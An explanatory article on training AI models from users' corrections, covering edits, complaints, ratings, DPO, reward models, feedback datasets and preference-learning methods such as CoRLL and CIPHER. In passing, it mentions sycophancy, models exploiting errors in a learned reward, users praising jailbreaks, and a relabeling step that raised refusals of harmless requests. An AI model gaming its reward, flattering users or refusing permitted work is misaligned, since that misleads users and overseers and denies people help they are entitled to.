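# Training AI models on users' corrections to personalize their behavior

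## What a log of corrections contains and how a model learns from it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that generate text piece by piece from patterns they learned in training. Users often correct these assistants by rewriting a draft, pointing out a mistake, rephrasing a request or pressing a thumbs-down. A correction here means anything a user does that shows how a model's response should have been different. Many providers store requests, responses and what users did next in an interaction log. Companies and academic researchers use such logs as training data.

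Training on corrections can fit an assistant to one person's habits and tastes, or it can improve the shared model, the single set of weights used for every user. The same log can serve both purposes, which causes much of the difficulty.

### One user, three corrections

Suppose a user corrects an assistant three times in a week. In a paragraph for a school newsletter, the assistant dates the first Moon landing to 1968, and the user changes the year to 1969. It drafts an email, and the user deletes the greeting. It writes a note on a relative's medicines, with a warning that two of them are dangerous together, and the user deletes the warning.

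These corrections look much the same in the log, where each is a text followed by the same text with a few words changed or removed, but they call for very different treatment. The new date is a general correction. The year 1969 is right whoever asks, so the change should apply to every user who makes the same request. The deleted greeting is a personal correction, because it expresses one user's taste and plenty of other people want their emails to begin politely. The deleted medicine warning is harder to judge. The user may have already talked to a doctor about the combination, or may have just found the warning alarming. A shared model that learned to leave out such warnings would leave them out for people who have never heard of the danger. Even an assistant trained for this user alone might omit the next warning, about two other medicines, so perhaps no model should learn from this edit.

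Anyone who trains on corrections therefore has to ask whether a correction is informative, whom it should affect, and whether it is safe to learn. The answer to one question doesn't determine the others. The deleted warning is quite informative about what the user wanted, but learning from it may still be unsafe.

### What one record holds

A log record contains the context, x, the model's response, y, and what the user did next. The context includes the user's request and anything else the model received, such as earlier messages or the contents of the screen. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses y′ for the user's edited version of the response. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses o for the user's follow-up message, so its records have the form (x, y,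 o). A long conversation yields one such record for each response that the user answered, and the contexts overlap because each contains all the turns before it.

| What the user did | What it reveals | What it leaves out | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the response (y′) | Where the problem lay, and a text the user preferred | The reason | From a keystroke to a long rewrite |
| Wrote a follow-up message (o) | Often the complaint itself, in words | Usually the text the user wanted | A sentence or two |
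| Rated the response | Approval or disapproval | What was wrong, and where | A click |
| Nothing | Very little | Whether the user was content, gave up or never read it | None |

Researchers often use edit distance to measure the effort an edit takes. Gao and colleagues count the fewest tokens (words or fragments of words) that a user must insert, delete or replace to turn y into y′, and their system is designed to keep the total low over time. This measure is convenient but crude. Deleting a thirty-word warning scores about thirty even though it takes a second, while the new date scores about one, though the user may have had to look it up.

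A follow-up message can supply the reason that an edit lacks. The user may report that the code crashed, or complain that the answer ignored the requested format. Many follow-up messages contain no feedback, though, and identifying the ones that do is a separate problem. In *Learning through Discernment*, a study of small models that train every night on their users' reactions, Kongsilp (2026) points out that people often thank an assistant for a failed attempt out of politeness and move on. Kongsilp also notes that a reaction, however well it is interpreted, contains no information that the user did not have. For example, someone who believes that the Moon landing took place in 1968 will not correct a model that gives that year.

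Ratings are easy to interpret but rare. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe a chatbot that Meta opened to the public with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each message. Users liked 4% of the largest version's messages and disliked about 3%. The other 93% drew no rating, and a researcher has to decide what that silence means. Gao and colleagues set y′ = y when the user makes no edit, so an untouched response counts as having required no effort from the user. Kongsilp's system treats silence as unclear and learns nothing from it. The first reading seems reasonable when the user goes on to send the draft, but Kongsilp's caution is easier to defend when a chat simply stops.

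### How this differs from paid comparison

Most feedback data for language models has come from annotators whom companies pay to compare responses, rather than from users' corrections. Lambert (2025) gives an insider's account of this trade in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions. Annotators then see two responses to the same prompt and mark which is better, often on a scale with options such as "A much better" and "A slightly better". A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

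A log of corrections costs far less to collect than annotators' comparisons of responses, and it reflects what people really ask for. It is also less controlled, because users normally see only one response, with no second one to compare it with, and follow no instructions. But a user correcting an email knows what the email is for, which no annotator does.

Annotators have their own biases, such as a preference for long answers or certain formatting. Lambert also reports an open question about sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user when the situation calls for correction or disagreement. The question is whether the person who judges a response should be the same person who wrote the prompt. A buyer of annotations can give these roles to different people, but in a log of corrections the user always fills both.

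### From a record to a changed model

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets, and on its prompt, the text it receives when it is used. A provider can therefore act on a correction without any training, by storing a note such as "no greetings in emails" as a personal memory and adding it to that user's prompts. Gao and colleagues use this approach, partly because fine-tuning a model for each of millions of users would be expensive. The methods below change the weights instead.

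**Supervised fine-tuning** is the simplest method. Developers give the model a context and a target text, then adjust the model's weights to make each token of the target more probable given the tokens before it. In the newsletter example, the target is y′, the paragraph with the corrected year, 1969. The basic form of the method gives the corrected year no more emphasis than the words the user left unchanged, and it doesn't use the rejected year, 1968.

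A **preference pair** consists of a chosen response and a rejected response to the same context. An edit supplies such a pair, with the edited text y′ chosen and the original y rejected. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score r and a judge prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). The function σ converts the difference in scores into a probability, which is 50% when the scores are equal. From many pairs, developers can train a reward model, a separate network that assigns a score to any response.

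**Reinforcement learning** then uses that score as a reward, a number that training tries to increase. The model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The trouble is that a reward model only approximates people's judgment. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Training maximizes

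average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π stands for the probabilities of the model in training and π₀ for those of the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and β sets the price of parting.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Lambert sets out the derivation. The objective has an exact solution, in which each response gets a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Solving this for r expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the context. When one compares two responses to the same context, that term cancels, and each pair gives the loss

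−log σ( β · [ log π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x) − log π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ] )

Before training, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the edited version and halves that of the original, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss depends only on how the edited version's probability changes relative to the original's. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers both probabilities but lowers the original's more, so training on an edit can leave the edited version less likely than it was before.

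All of these methods can change every weight in a model or only a few. An **adapter** is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million, which makes it practical to keep one adapter per user. In Kongsilp's experiments, a rank-8 adapter holds everything the assistant has learned, and each night supervised fine-tuning and DPO update it for at most 40 steps.

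Training also depends on which model wrote the responses in the log. Data is **on-policy** when the model being trained produced it, and **off-policy** when another model did, including an earlier version of the same model. Logs tend to become off-policy because providers replace their models but keep the old conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained small open models on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. An unbiased update would have required the probabilities that those models assigned to their own words. WildChat doesn't include them, so the team used an approximation. A complaint about an older model's mistake is also less useful for training a model that no longer makes that mistake.

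### Early systems that learned from their users

Some of the first evidence from a commercial service came from machine translation. For *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues worked with eBay, where shoppers could rate the Spanish translation of a product title from one to five stars. The log contained 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. When three bilingual experts rated a sample of 1,000 titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05), although the experts hardly agreed with one another either. Using the stars as a reward did not change translation quality, and neither did using the same stars in random order.

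The team then trained on shoppers' behavior. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the query indicated which Spanish terms the shopper would have used. Training on this signal raised BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, from 28.4 to 34.5. Training on the logged translations without filtering them by feedback reached 34.4, so most of the gain had little to do with feedback. The clearest effect of the clicks and queries was on vocabulary, as the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 63% to 68%.

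A year later, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that asked for corrections. It estimated from each message whether its partner was satisfied. If the partner seemed satisfied, the message became an example to imitate. Otherwise, the bot apologized and asked, "What should I have said instead?" About half of the answers were lines the bot could have used word for word; the rest were suggestions, instructions or lists of options. Training on both the satisfied partners' messages and the corrections improved the bot's accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.7% when the bot had started from 20,000 ordinary training examples, but only from 44.7% to 46.3% when it had started from 131,000. Training on the bot's own replies made it worse, even when those replies had seemed to satisfy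 its partner. The partners were paid crowdworkers, so the experiment could not show whether ordinary users would answer the bot's question.

BlenderBot 3 collected feedback from the public for retraining in large batches instead of live updates. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. An automatic classifier identified about 30% of the participants as baiting or abusing the bot. Human evaluators rated 94.4% of responses from the retrained model, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

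In trials on a smaller model, training directly on users' thumbs brought no significant gain. The improvement came when the team first trained a reward model and used it to label all of the bot's messages, including the great majority that no user had rated. A reward model trained on 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers classified 88.8% of test messages correctly, compared with 80.7% for one trained on 94,428 user reactions. Paid annotators had also labeled the test messages, which favors the model trained on paid labels. Adding the users' reactions to the paid labels, after removing those of users who looked unreliable, raised accuracy only to 89.2%.

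## Finding corrections in conversation logs and judging what they are worth

BlenderBot 3 had rating buttons, and the self-feeding chatbot asked people what it should have said. Most stored conversations include neither kind of feedback, so researchers look for corrections in users' next messages. They rely mainly on two public logs. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million, held with 25 models, mostly by people who were trying the models out.

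### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) divides users' reactions into five kinds. A member of the research team read 300 LMSYS conversations and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback. The examples below show what each kind might look like after an assistant wrongly says the first Moon landing was in 1968.

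| Kind of feedback | Example | Pieces found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I meant the year people first walked on the Moon." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, it was 1969." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure? Is that the year of the landing?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

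These reactions are useful for training in different ways. "No, it was 1969" contains the right answer, while "That's wrong" only marks the response as bad. A rephrased request can produce a preference pair if the model's second attempt is better than its first. A request for clarification is weaker evidence of failure, because the user may just want to know more. Don-Yehiya and colleagues still count it as negative, reasoning that the user is asking for something the response should have contained.

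A second annotator reread 68 of the conversations. The two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 on whether a passage was feedback at all, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Any automatic labeler therefore has to learn a distinction that careful readers sometimes disagree on.

### Labeling a log with a language model

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, to find feedback because a million conversations are too many to read by hand. In the prompt, they defined the five kinds of feedback and told the model to copy out each passage of feedback and name its kind. A script then discarded any passage that did not appear in the user's own messages. Mixtral flagged 134 passages in the hand-labeled conversations, and 58 of them really were feedback, a precision of 43%. Its recall, the share of real feedback that it found, was 58%. It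 assigned the right kind to only 38 of the 101 pieces of feedback.

The method depended on the definitions. When the team instead asked Mixtral for any sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels. It often marked the user's original request, made before there was any response to judge. With the definitions, some of its errors were debatable. One user asked how the model worked and then whether they could build it on their own computer. Mixtral labeled the second question a request for clarification, while the annotator considered it a new request. Applied to the whole log, the method produced 173,859 pieces of feedback, about 15 negative for each positive.

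Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) set a harder test in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, so a model also had to recognize messages without feedback. GPT-4o-mini, given a new prompt with worked examples, separated feedback from other messages with 81% accuracy in short excerpts but only 42% in full conversations. In the full conversations, it found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was correct.

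A larger model did better. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o nine criteria for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators about dissatisfaction almost as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.50 against 0.54). When it flagged a message as dissatisfied, it was right 83% of the time, but it found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages. All three labelers are models from 2023 or 2024, and current models are probably better at the task.

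Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues labeled, feedback made up more than half of later user turns. In their WildChat sample, it appeared in 30 of 34 second messages and 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. Shi and colleagues found it in only 13% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and the model labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

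Part of the gap comes from sampling. Liu and colleagues' WildChat sample is small, and they took their LMSYS conversations from those where Don-Yehiya's team had already found feedback. The definitions also differ. Someone polishing an essay over ten messages asks for a change in nearly every one, and under a broad definition, each request counts as a complaint about the previous draft.

The researchers disagree on which reactions are positive. Peng and colleagues treat a related follow-up question as "positive engagement", a sign that the user found the response worth pursuing. Under the five-part classification, a very similar question can count as a request for clarification, which is negative. The same message could raise a response's score in one dataset and lower it in another.

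### Separating general from personal corrections

Identifying a correction doesn't determine which users it should affect. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. In the five-part classification, this is an error pointed out with a correction, as is "No, it was 1969." But a shared model that learned from it would start giving vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

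The team therefore removed the praise and gave Gemini 3 Flash each remaining piece of feedback with its conversation. They asked whether acting on the feedback would improve the response for another user with the same question. Feedback counted as general if it concerned factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or crucial omissions. Feedback about matters of taste, such as tone or length, or about the user's own circumstances did not count. Gemini classified 47.9% of the feedback as general. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the classifications, confirmed 86.1%, rejected 7.3%, and lacked the knowledge to assess the rest.

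By this test, about half of the criticism in a log is unsuitable for training a shared model, though much of it could be well suited to training a personal assistant. The share depends on the prompt, which lists length as a matter of taste. But if nine in ten users ask for a shorter answer to some question, a shorter answer would probably suit most people who ask it. Shi and colleagues took this more statistical view when building a test set. They grouped similar requests and preferences into 70 clusters and kept the ten examples with the most typical preferences from each.

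Neither approach reliably detects when a user is mistaken. A user who insists that the Moon landing took place in 1968 appears to be reporting a factual error, which would be a general correction. Only the labeling model's knowledge can keep that complaint out of the training data.

### Turning labels into training data

In their 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues first tried the simplest method, fine-tuning three models on about 8,400 responses that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models to their original versions in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the original versions had only been pretrained on text and had never learned to chat, so almost any conversations would have helped. GPT-4 preferred the largest model trained on praised responses to the original in 78% of comparisons, and preferred the same model trained on random LMSYS conversations in 75%, so the praise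 itself seems to have added little.

The team then added complaints using KTO, which trains on single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. This raised the figure from 78% to 79%.

**WildFeedback** turns complaints into preference pairs. GPT-4o summarizes what the user wanted, for example "concise and direct answers", and writes a new response using that summary as an instruction. The new response becomes the chosen one and the original the rejected one. Because some users want explicit or harmful material, Shi and colleagues also told GPT-4o to keep its response safe. They obtained 20,281 pairs.

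Training on these pairs raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions. Training on a similar number of pairs that GPT-4o had written and judged without user feedback raised the rate to 32.5%. For another model, Qwen 2, the pairs without user feedback worked slightly better. Much of the gain therefore came from imitating a stronger model.

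**WildReward** is a reward model trained directly on users' reactions. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b place each reaction on a five-level scale: rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They dropped most of the neutral cases, which left about 186,000 responses with scores y from 1 to 4. With no pairs to fit a Bradley–Terry model, the team used ordinal regression, in which the model estimates the probability that a user's satisfaction exceeds each level. The reward is

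R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, a little above the middle of the scale.

On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore misleading style, the larger WildReward model chose the better response 69.7% of the time. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, WildReward scored 86.0%, but six of the eight conventional models scored above 90%. With the amount of data held fixed, reactions from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

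A few bad labels had a large effect on safety. Users sometimes complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the dataset, and corrected their labels. This raised the share of test cases in which the smaller WildReward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. But on harmless requests, the share of cases in which it preferred a helpful answer fell from 97% to 72%.

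Praise can mislead in the same direction. Liu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity score to compare prompts from both logs, with 1,000 in each group. Prompts whose responses drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. The team read examples and found users praising models for answering inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of the praised conversations were attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its safety rules. Refusals explain few of the complaints, however, because they made up less than 3% of responses in every group.

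### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether the reason a user gives in a complaint is useful for training. From each log, they took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained. They had GPT-4o-mini answer the original request twice, once seeing only the request and once also seeing the first response and the complaint. For comparison, it answered 20,000 randomly chosen requests. They then fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of answers.

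They tested the trained models on MTBench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by people, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench, which draws on real conversations. GPT-4 graded the answers. The table gives the scores for the models trained on WildChat.

| Training data | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
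| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training sets, the one made by showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best results on MTBench and the worst on WildBench. With LMSYS data, showing it the complaint improved Vicuna's MTBench score but not Mistral's, and again lowered both models' WildBench scores.

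Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already detailed, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow stated ones less closely. The pasta example shows how this could happen. Given the complaint, GPT-4o-mini writes a vegan recipe, and training on that recipe teaches the model to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan dish. The team did not filter out such personal corrections, and their labeler also labeled some ordinary messages as complaints.

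Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that feedback is valuable but that the usual way of testing it doesn't show this. They took 1,000 pieces of general feedback from real conversations and had two models revise the criticized responses, once with the feedback and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the feedback and judged whether each revision had addressed it. Feedback raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for the large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the small one, Qwen3-8B.

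The same judge then compared the two revisions side by side, this time without seeing the feedback. It chose the revision written without feedback more often, by 55% to 33% for the large model and 52% to 35% for the small one. When only the feedback-based revision had solved the problem, the judge chose it in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think such judges reward polish. In a related test, revisions made without feedback changed style more often than substance.

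The figures for problems solved in real conversations should be read with caution. When a human annotator checked 63 of the judge's verdicts, their agreement was not far above chance (a kappa of 0.24). The measure also favors feedback by design, since it is based on whether a revision did what the user wanted, and only one of the two revisions was written with that information.

A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence. The team planted errors in good responses to 500 difficult requests, for example by reversing cause and effect, and generated a matching complaint for each. The judge and the annotator agreed well (kappa 0.81). Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 49% to 81% for the small one. More specific complaints helped more. For the small model, explaining how to fix the error added 32 percentage points, describing the problem added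 17, and just saying "wrong" added 10. However, all of these complaints were written to match a known error, and real users' complaints often do not match one.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Both teams found that an automatic judge tends to favor responses written without feedback, but they disagree about why. Part of the reason is that the judge hasn't seen the user's complaint. When Liu and colleagues hid the complaint from their reward model, it preferred the feedback-based answer in only 19% of LMSYS comparisons and 9% of WildChat ones. When they included the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%, which removes most of the penalty but still gives the feedback-based answers no advantage.

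The experiments also measured different things. Liu and colleagues trained models and tested them on new requests, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised existing responses without training a model, though they expect their findings to hold in training too. A complaint can help repair the response it refers to but teach a model little about the next user's request. There is good evidence that complaints help repair responses, at least when the complaint is correct. It is still unclear whether responses rewritten this way make better training data.

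### Who comments, and what silence hides

All of these datasets depend on who used the service and who chose to react. WildChat's users got free access in return for sharing their conversations, so people with confidential work or private worries are probably underrepresented. WildChat also has little data on any one person over time, which makes it a better source of general corrections than of personal ones. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes, could link conversations in a newer release of WildChat only by scrambled internet addresses and location. After cleaning, the dataset had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of fewer than 1.4 per address.

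The users in a log who react to responses are not typical either. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 responses, of which 800 are good. If users rate 2% of the good responses and 20% of the bad ones, the log will contain 16 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. Only 29% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the responses were good. Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random" because whether a user rates a response depends on the quality that the rating is supposed to measure.

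Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not solve the problem. The same 16 and 40 ratings would also come from an assistant with only 400 good responses if users rated 4% of the good ones and about 6.7% of the bad ones, so the counts alone cannot distinguish the two assistants. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) demonstrated this problem in a simulation that used GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that grouped conversations by topic was off by 4 to 13 points when given rough prior knowledge of how often users leave each kind of rating, and by 22 to 33 points without it.

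This bias affects which problems a model learns to fix. In WildChat, Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, and they warn that their dataset may underrepresent satisfied users. If most users like long answers but only those who dislike them comment, training on the complaints will make the answers worse for most people.

Many users say nothing when a response fails, so silence is not reliable evidence of approval. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to examine 100,000 WildChat conversations. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some users accepted a confident wrong answer, some received a plausible answer to a question they had not meant to ask, and some left.

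An AI annotator produced these figures, and most of the conversations contained only one user message, so users had no chance to complain within the chat. Among conversations with several user messages, half of the failures were still invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The newer models failed much less often. Most of their failures were also invisible, but this was almost inevitable because each conversation had only one user message.

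Counting every conversation without a complaint as a success would have mislabeled 49,368 of these 100,000 conversations. Peng and colleagues instead treated a neutral message as positive only if the user had praised a response on a similar topic within two turns, a rule that held in 18 of the 20 cases they checked. This recovered about 12,000 examples, and they discarded the rest of the neutral messages.

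## Learning from the edits users make

With most complaints, researchers have to guess what text the user wanted. An edit provides that text, though it is seldom the best possible version. Someone who corrects the date in a newsletter paragraph may leave two clumsy sentences unchanged because they are good enough. A model trained to treat the edited version as perfect will learn from the clumsy sentences too.

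### Learning from small improvements

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced coactive learning, an early theory of this problem designed with search engines, film recommendations and machine translation in mind. In each round, the system receives a context x and presents a result y, and the user returns a somewhat better result, y′. The utility U(x, y) measures how good a result is for the user, but the system never observes it. The regret in a round is the utility of the best possible result, y⋆, minus the utility of the one presented. The goal is to bring the average regret towards zero.

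How fast it falls depends on how much users improve what they get. Feedback is α-informative if

U(x, y′) − U(x, y) ≥ α · [U(x, y⋆) − U(x, y)]

for some α above 0 and no greater than 1. Suppose a draft is worth 6 to the user and the best possible text is worth 10. With α = 0.25, the edited text must be worth at least 7. Real users sometimes improve a text by less than this, or make it worse, so the theory adds an allowance ξ for each round, equal to the shortfall.

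The basic algorithm describes each result by a list of numerical features, φ(x, y), such as whether an email has a greeting. It gives each feature a weight and presents the result with the highest weighted sum. After each edit, it adds φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y) to the weights w, so if the user deletes a greeting, the weight on greetings falls by one. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that after T rounds

average regret ≤ Σξ / (αT) + 2R‖w⋆‖ / (α√T)

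where Σξ is the sum of the allowances, w⋆ holds the weights that describe the user's true utility, and R is the greatest length that φ can have.

The proof limits the total utility that users' edits can add. Each edit raises the inner product of w and w⋆ by exactly the utility it adds. But w grows slowly because the system always presents its highest-scoring result, so the edits can add at most 2R‖w⋆‖√T in total. If each edit also closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the best result, the average gap must shrink toward zero as T grows.

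Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the second term of the bound. If α is 0.1 instead of 0.5, that term is five times as large, and it takes 25 times as many rounds to make up for it. The first term does not shrink if users keep making mistakes at a steady rate. The guarantee also makes assumptions that are strong for a program that writes prose: that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that the user's tastes stay fixed, and that the system can find the highest-scoring result among all possible ones.

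Researchers did test the central idea, that users' actions point to something better, with people. Sixteen students each used Google to answer ten questions. When the researchers moved a student's clicked results to the top of the list, the new ranking was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%, based on five other people's assessments. This held even for students whose results the researchers had deliberately scrambled. However, the study used clicks rather than edits, and a search ranking is much easier to score than an email.

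*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to language models. Its bound drops the assumption of a weighted sum and replaces the second term with the total loss, divided by αT, of whatever method learns to tell the better text from the worse. The paper's algorithm, CoRLL, uses DPO as that method. The model writes a response, a user improves it, and DPO updates the model on the pair.

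An "expert" language model stood in for the user. In one test, it rewrote only the last five tokens of each summary, and CoRLL still improved the model. The model also improved when more than 35% of the edits treated as improvements had made the summary worse. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 67% of comparisons, with or without these mistakes. The figure was 56% for a model trained on the expert's choices between two of the model's own summaries. Part of this advantage probably comes from the simulated edits, which all added the expert's writing to the training data. A real user's edits would help as much only if the user wrote as well as the expert.

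### Turning edits into written preferences

Gao and colleagues work from a different assumption, which they call PRELUDE. In any given context, they suppose, a hidden preference drives the user's edits, and words can describe it, for example "bullet points, brief". A system that guessed the description correctly could write a draft that needed almost no editing. Their algorithm, CIPHER, builds up these guesses as a personal memory, without changing the model's weights. Each round has six steps:

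1. CIPHER converts the new context into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and retrieves the preference descriptions it inferred in the k most similar past contexts.
2. If k is greater than one, a language model merges these descriptions into one.
3. The model adds the merged description to its prompt and writes a draft.
4. The user edits the draft, or leaves it alone.
5. CIPHER computes the edit distance between the two versions.
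6. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the language model compares the versions and writes a new description that explains the change. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used. In both cases, it stores the description with the context's vector.

The threshold keeps the language model from having to explain tiny edits, from which it tends to conclude that the user has no preference, when in fact the draft already satisfied the user's preferences. The procedure needs at most three extra calls to the model per round, and it produces descriptions that the user can read and change.

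Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the user. The summaries covered five kinds of document and the emails covered four, and each kind had its own hidden preference, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages or playful storytelling for news articles. CIPHER was not told which kind of document it had. The simulated user first checked whether a draft satisfied the preference and edited only if it did not. The check was needed because GPT-4 always changed something when simply asked to edit.

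The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description, inferred from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description, revised every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same examples, with a preference inferred from them first | 40,747 | 24,292 |
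| CIPHER, merging five descriptions | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Assistant told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two-thirds for emails. With a different model for comparing contexts, the reduction for emails reached 73%. The methods that inferred a single description of the user's preferences for all contexts did worse on summaries than no learning. Such a description might call for bullet points, which suit a Wikipedia page but not a bedtime story, and the user then has to remove them from the story.

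Even so, CIPHER's drafts needed about five times as much editing as those of an assistant that knew the true preference. In just under half of the rounds, its description matched the right kind of document better than any other kind. Guessing would have achieved this in 20% of rounds for summaries and 25% for emails. Most of its failures on summaries came in the sixth step, where the language model often overlooked that the user wanted something "brief" and had trouble recognizing a preference for second-person narration. Descriptions also seem to have spread between contexts. The simulated user wanted direct questions and answers for film reviews, but by round 199 CIPHER's description included "Whimsical Clarity". It had used the word "whimsical" earlier for summaries of research papers.

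Only a few people took part in the evaluation. Seven acquaintances of the team compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73% of the pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one from the method that showed past edits. Three people then edited a mixed set of outputs. They left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. Because the researchers had told all of these people which preference to assume, the evaluation tested whether CIPHER's drafts satisfied a stated preference. It could not show whether CIPHER would discover the tastes of someone editing for their own purposes.

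### Three training signals from one edit

Developers can also train a model's weights on the same records. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a single edit yields three signals that researchers usually study separately.

Suppose a parent asks an assistant for a notice about a school bake sale. The assistant writes "The wonderful bake sale starts at 3 pm on Friday", and the parent changes this to "The bake sale starts at 4 pm on Friday". If each word or number counts as one token, the parent has deleted one token and replaced another, so the edit distance is 2. Misra and colleagues divide this distance by the draft's length, here ten tokens, which gives a cost c of 0.2.

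The edited sentence can serve as a supervised target. Training then maximizes

log π(y′|x)

and makes every word of the parent's version more probable, including the eight that came from the assistant.

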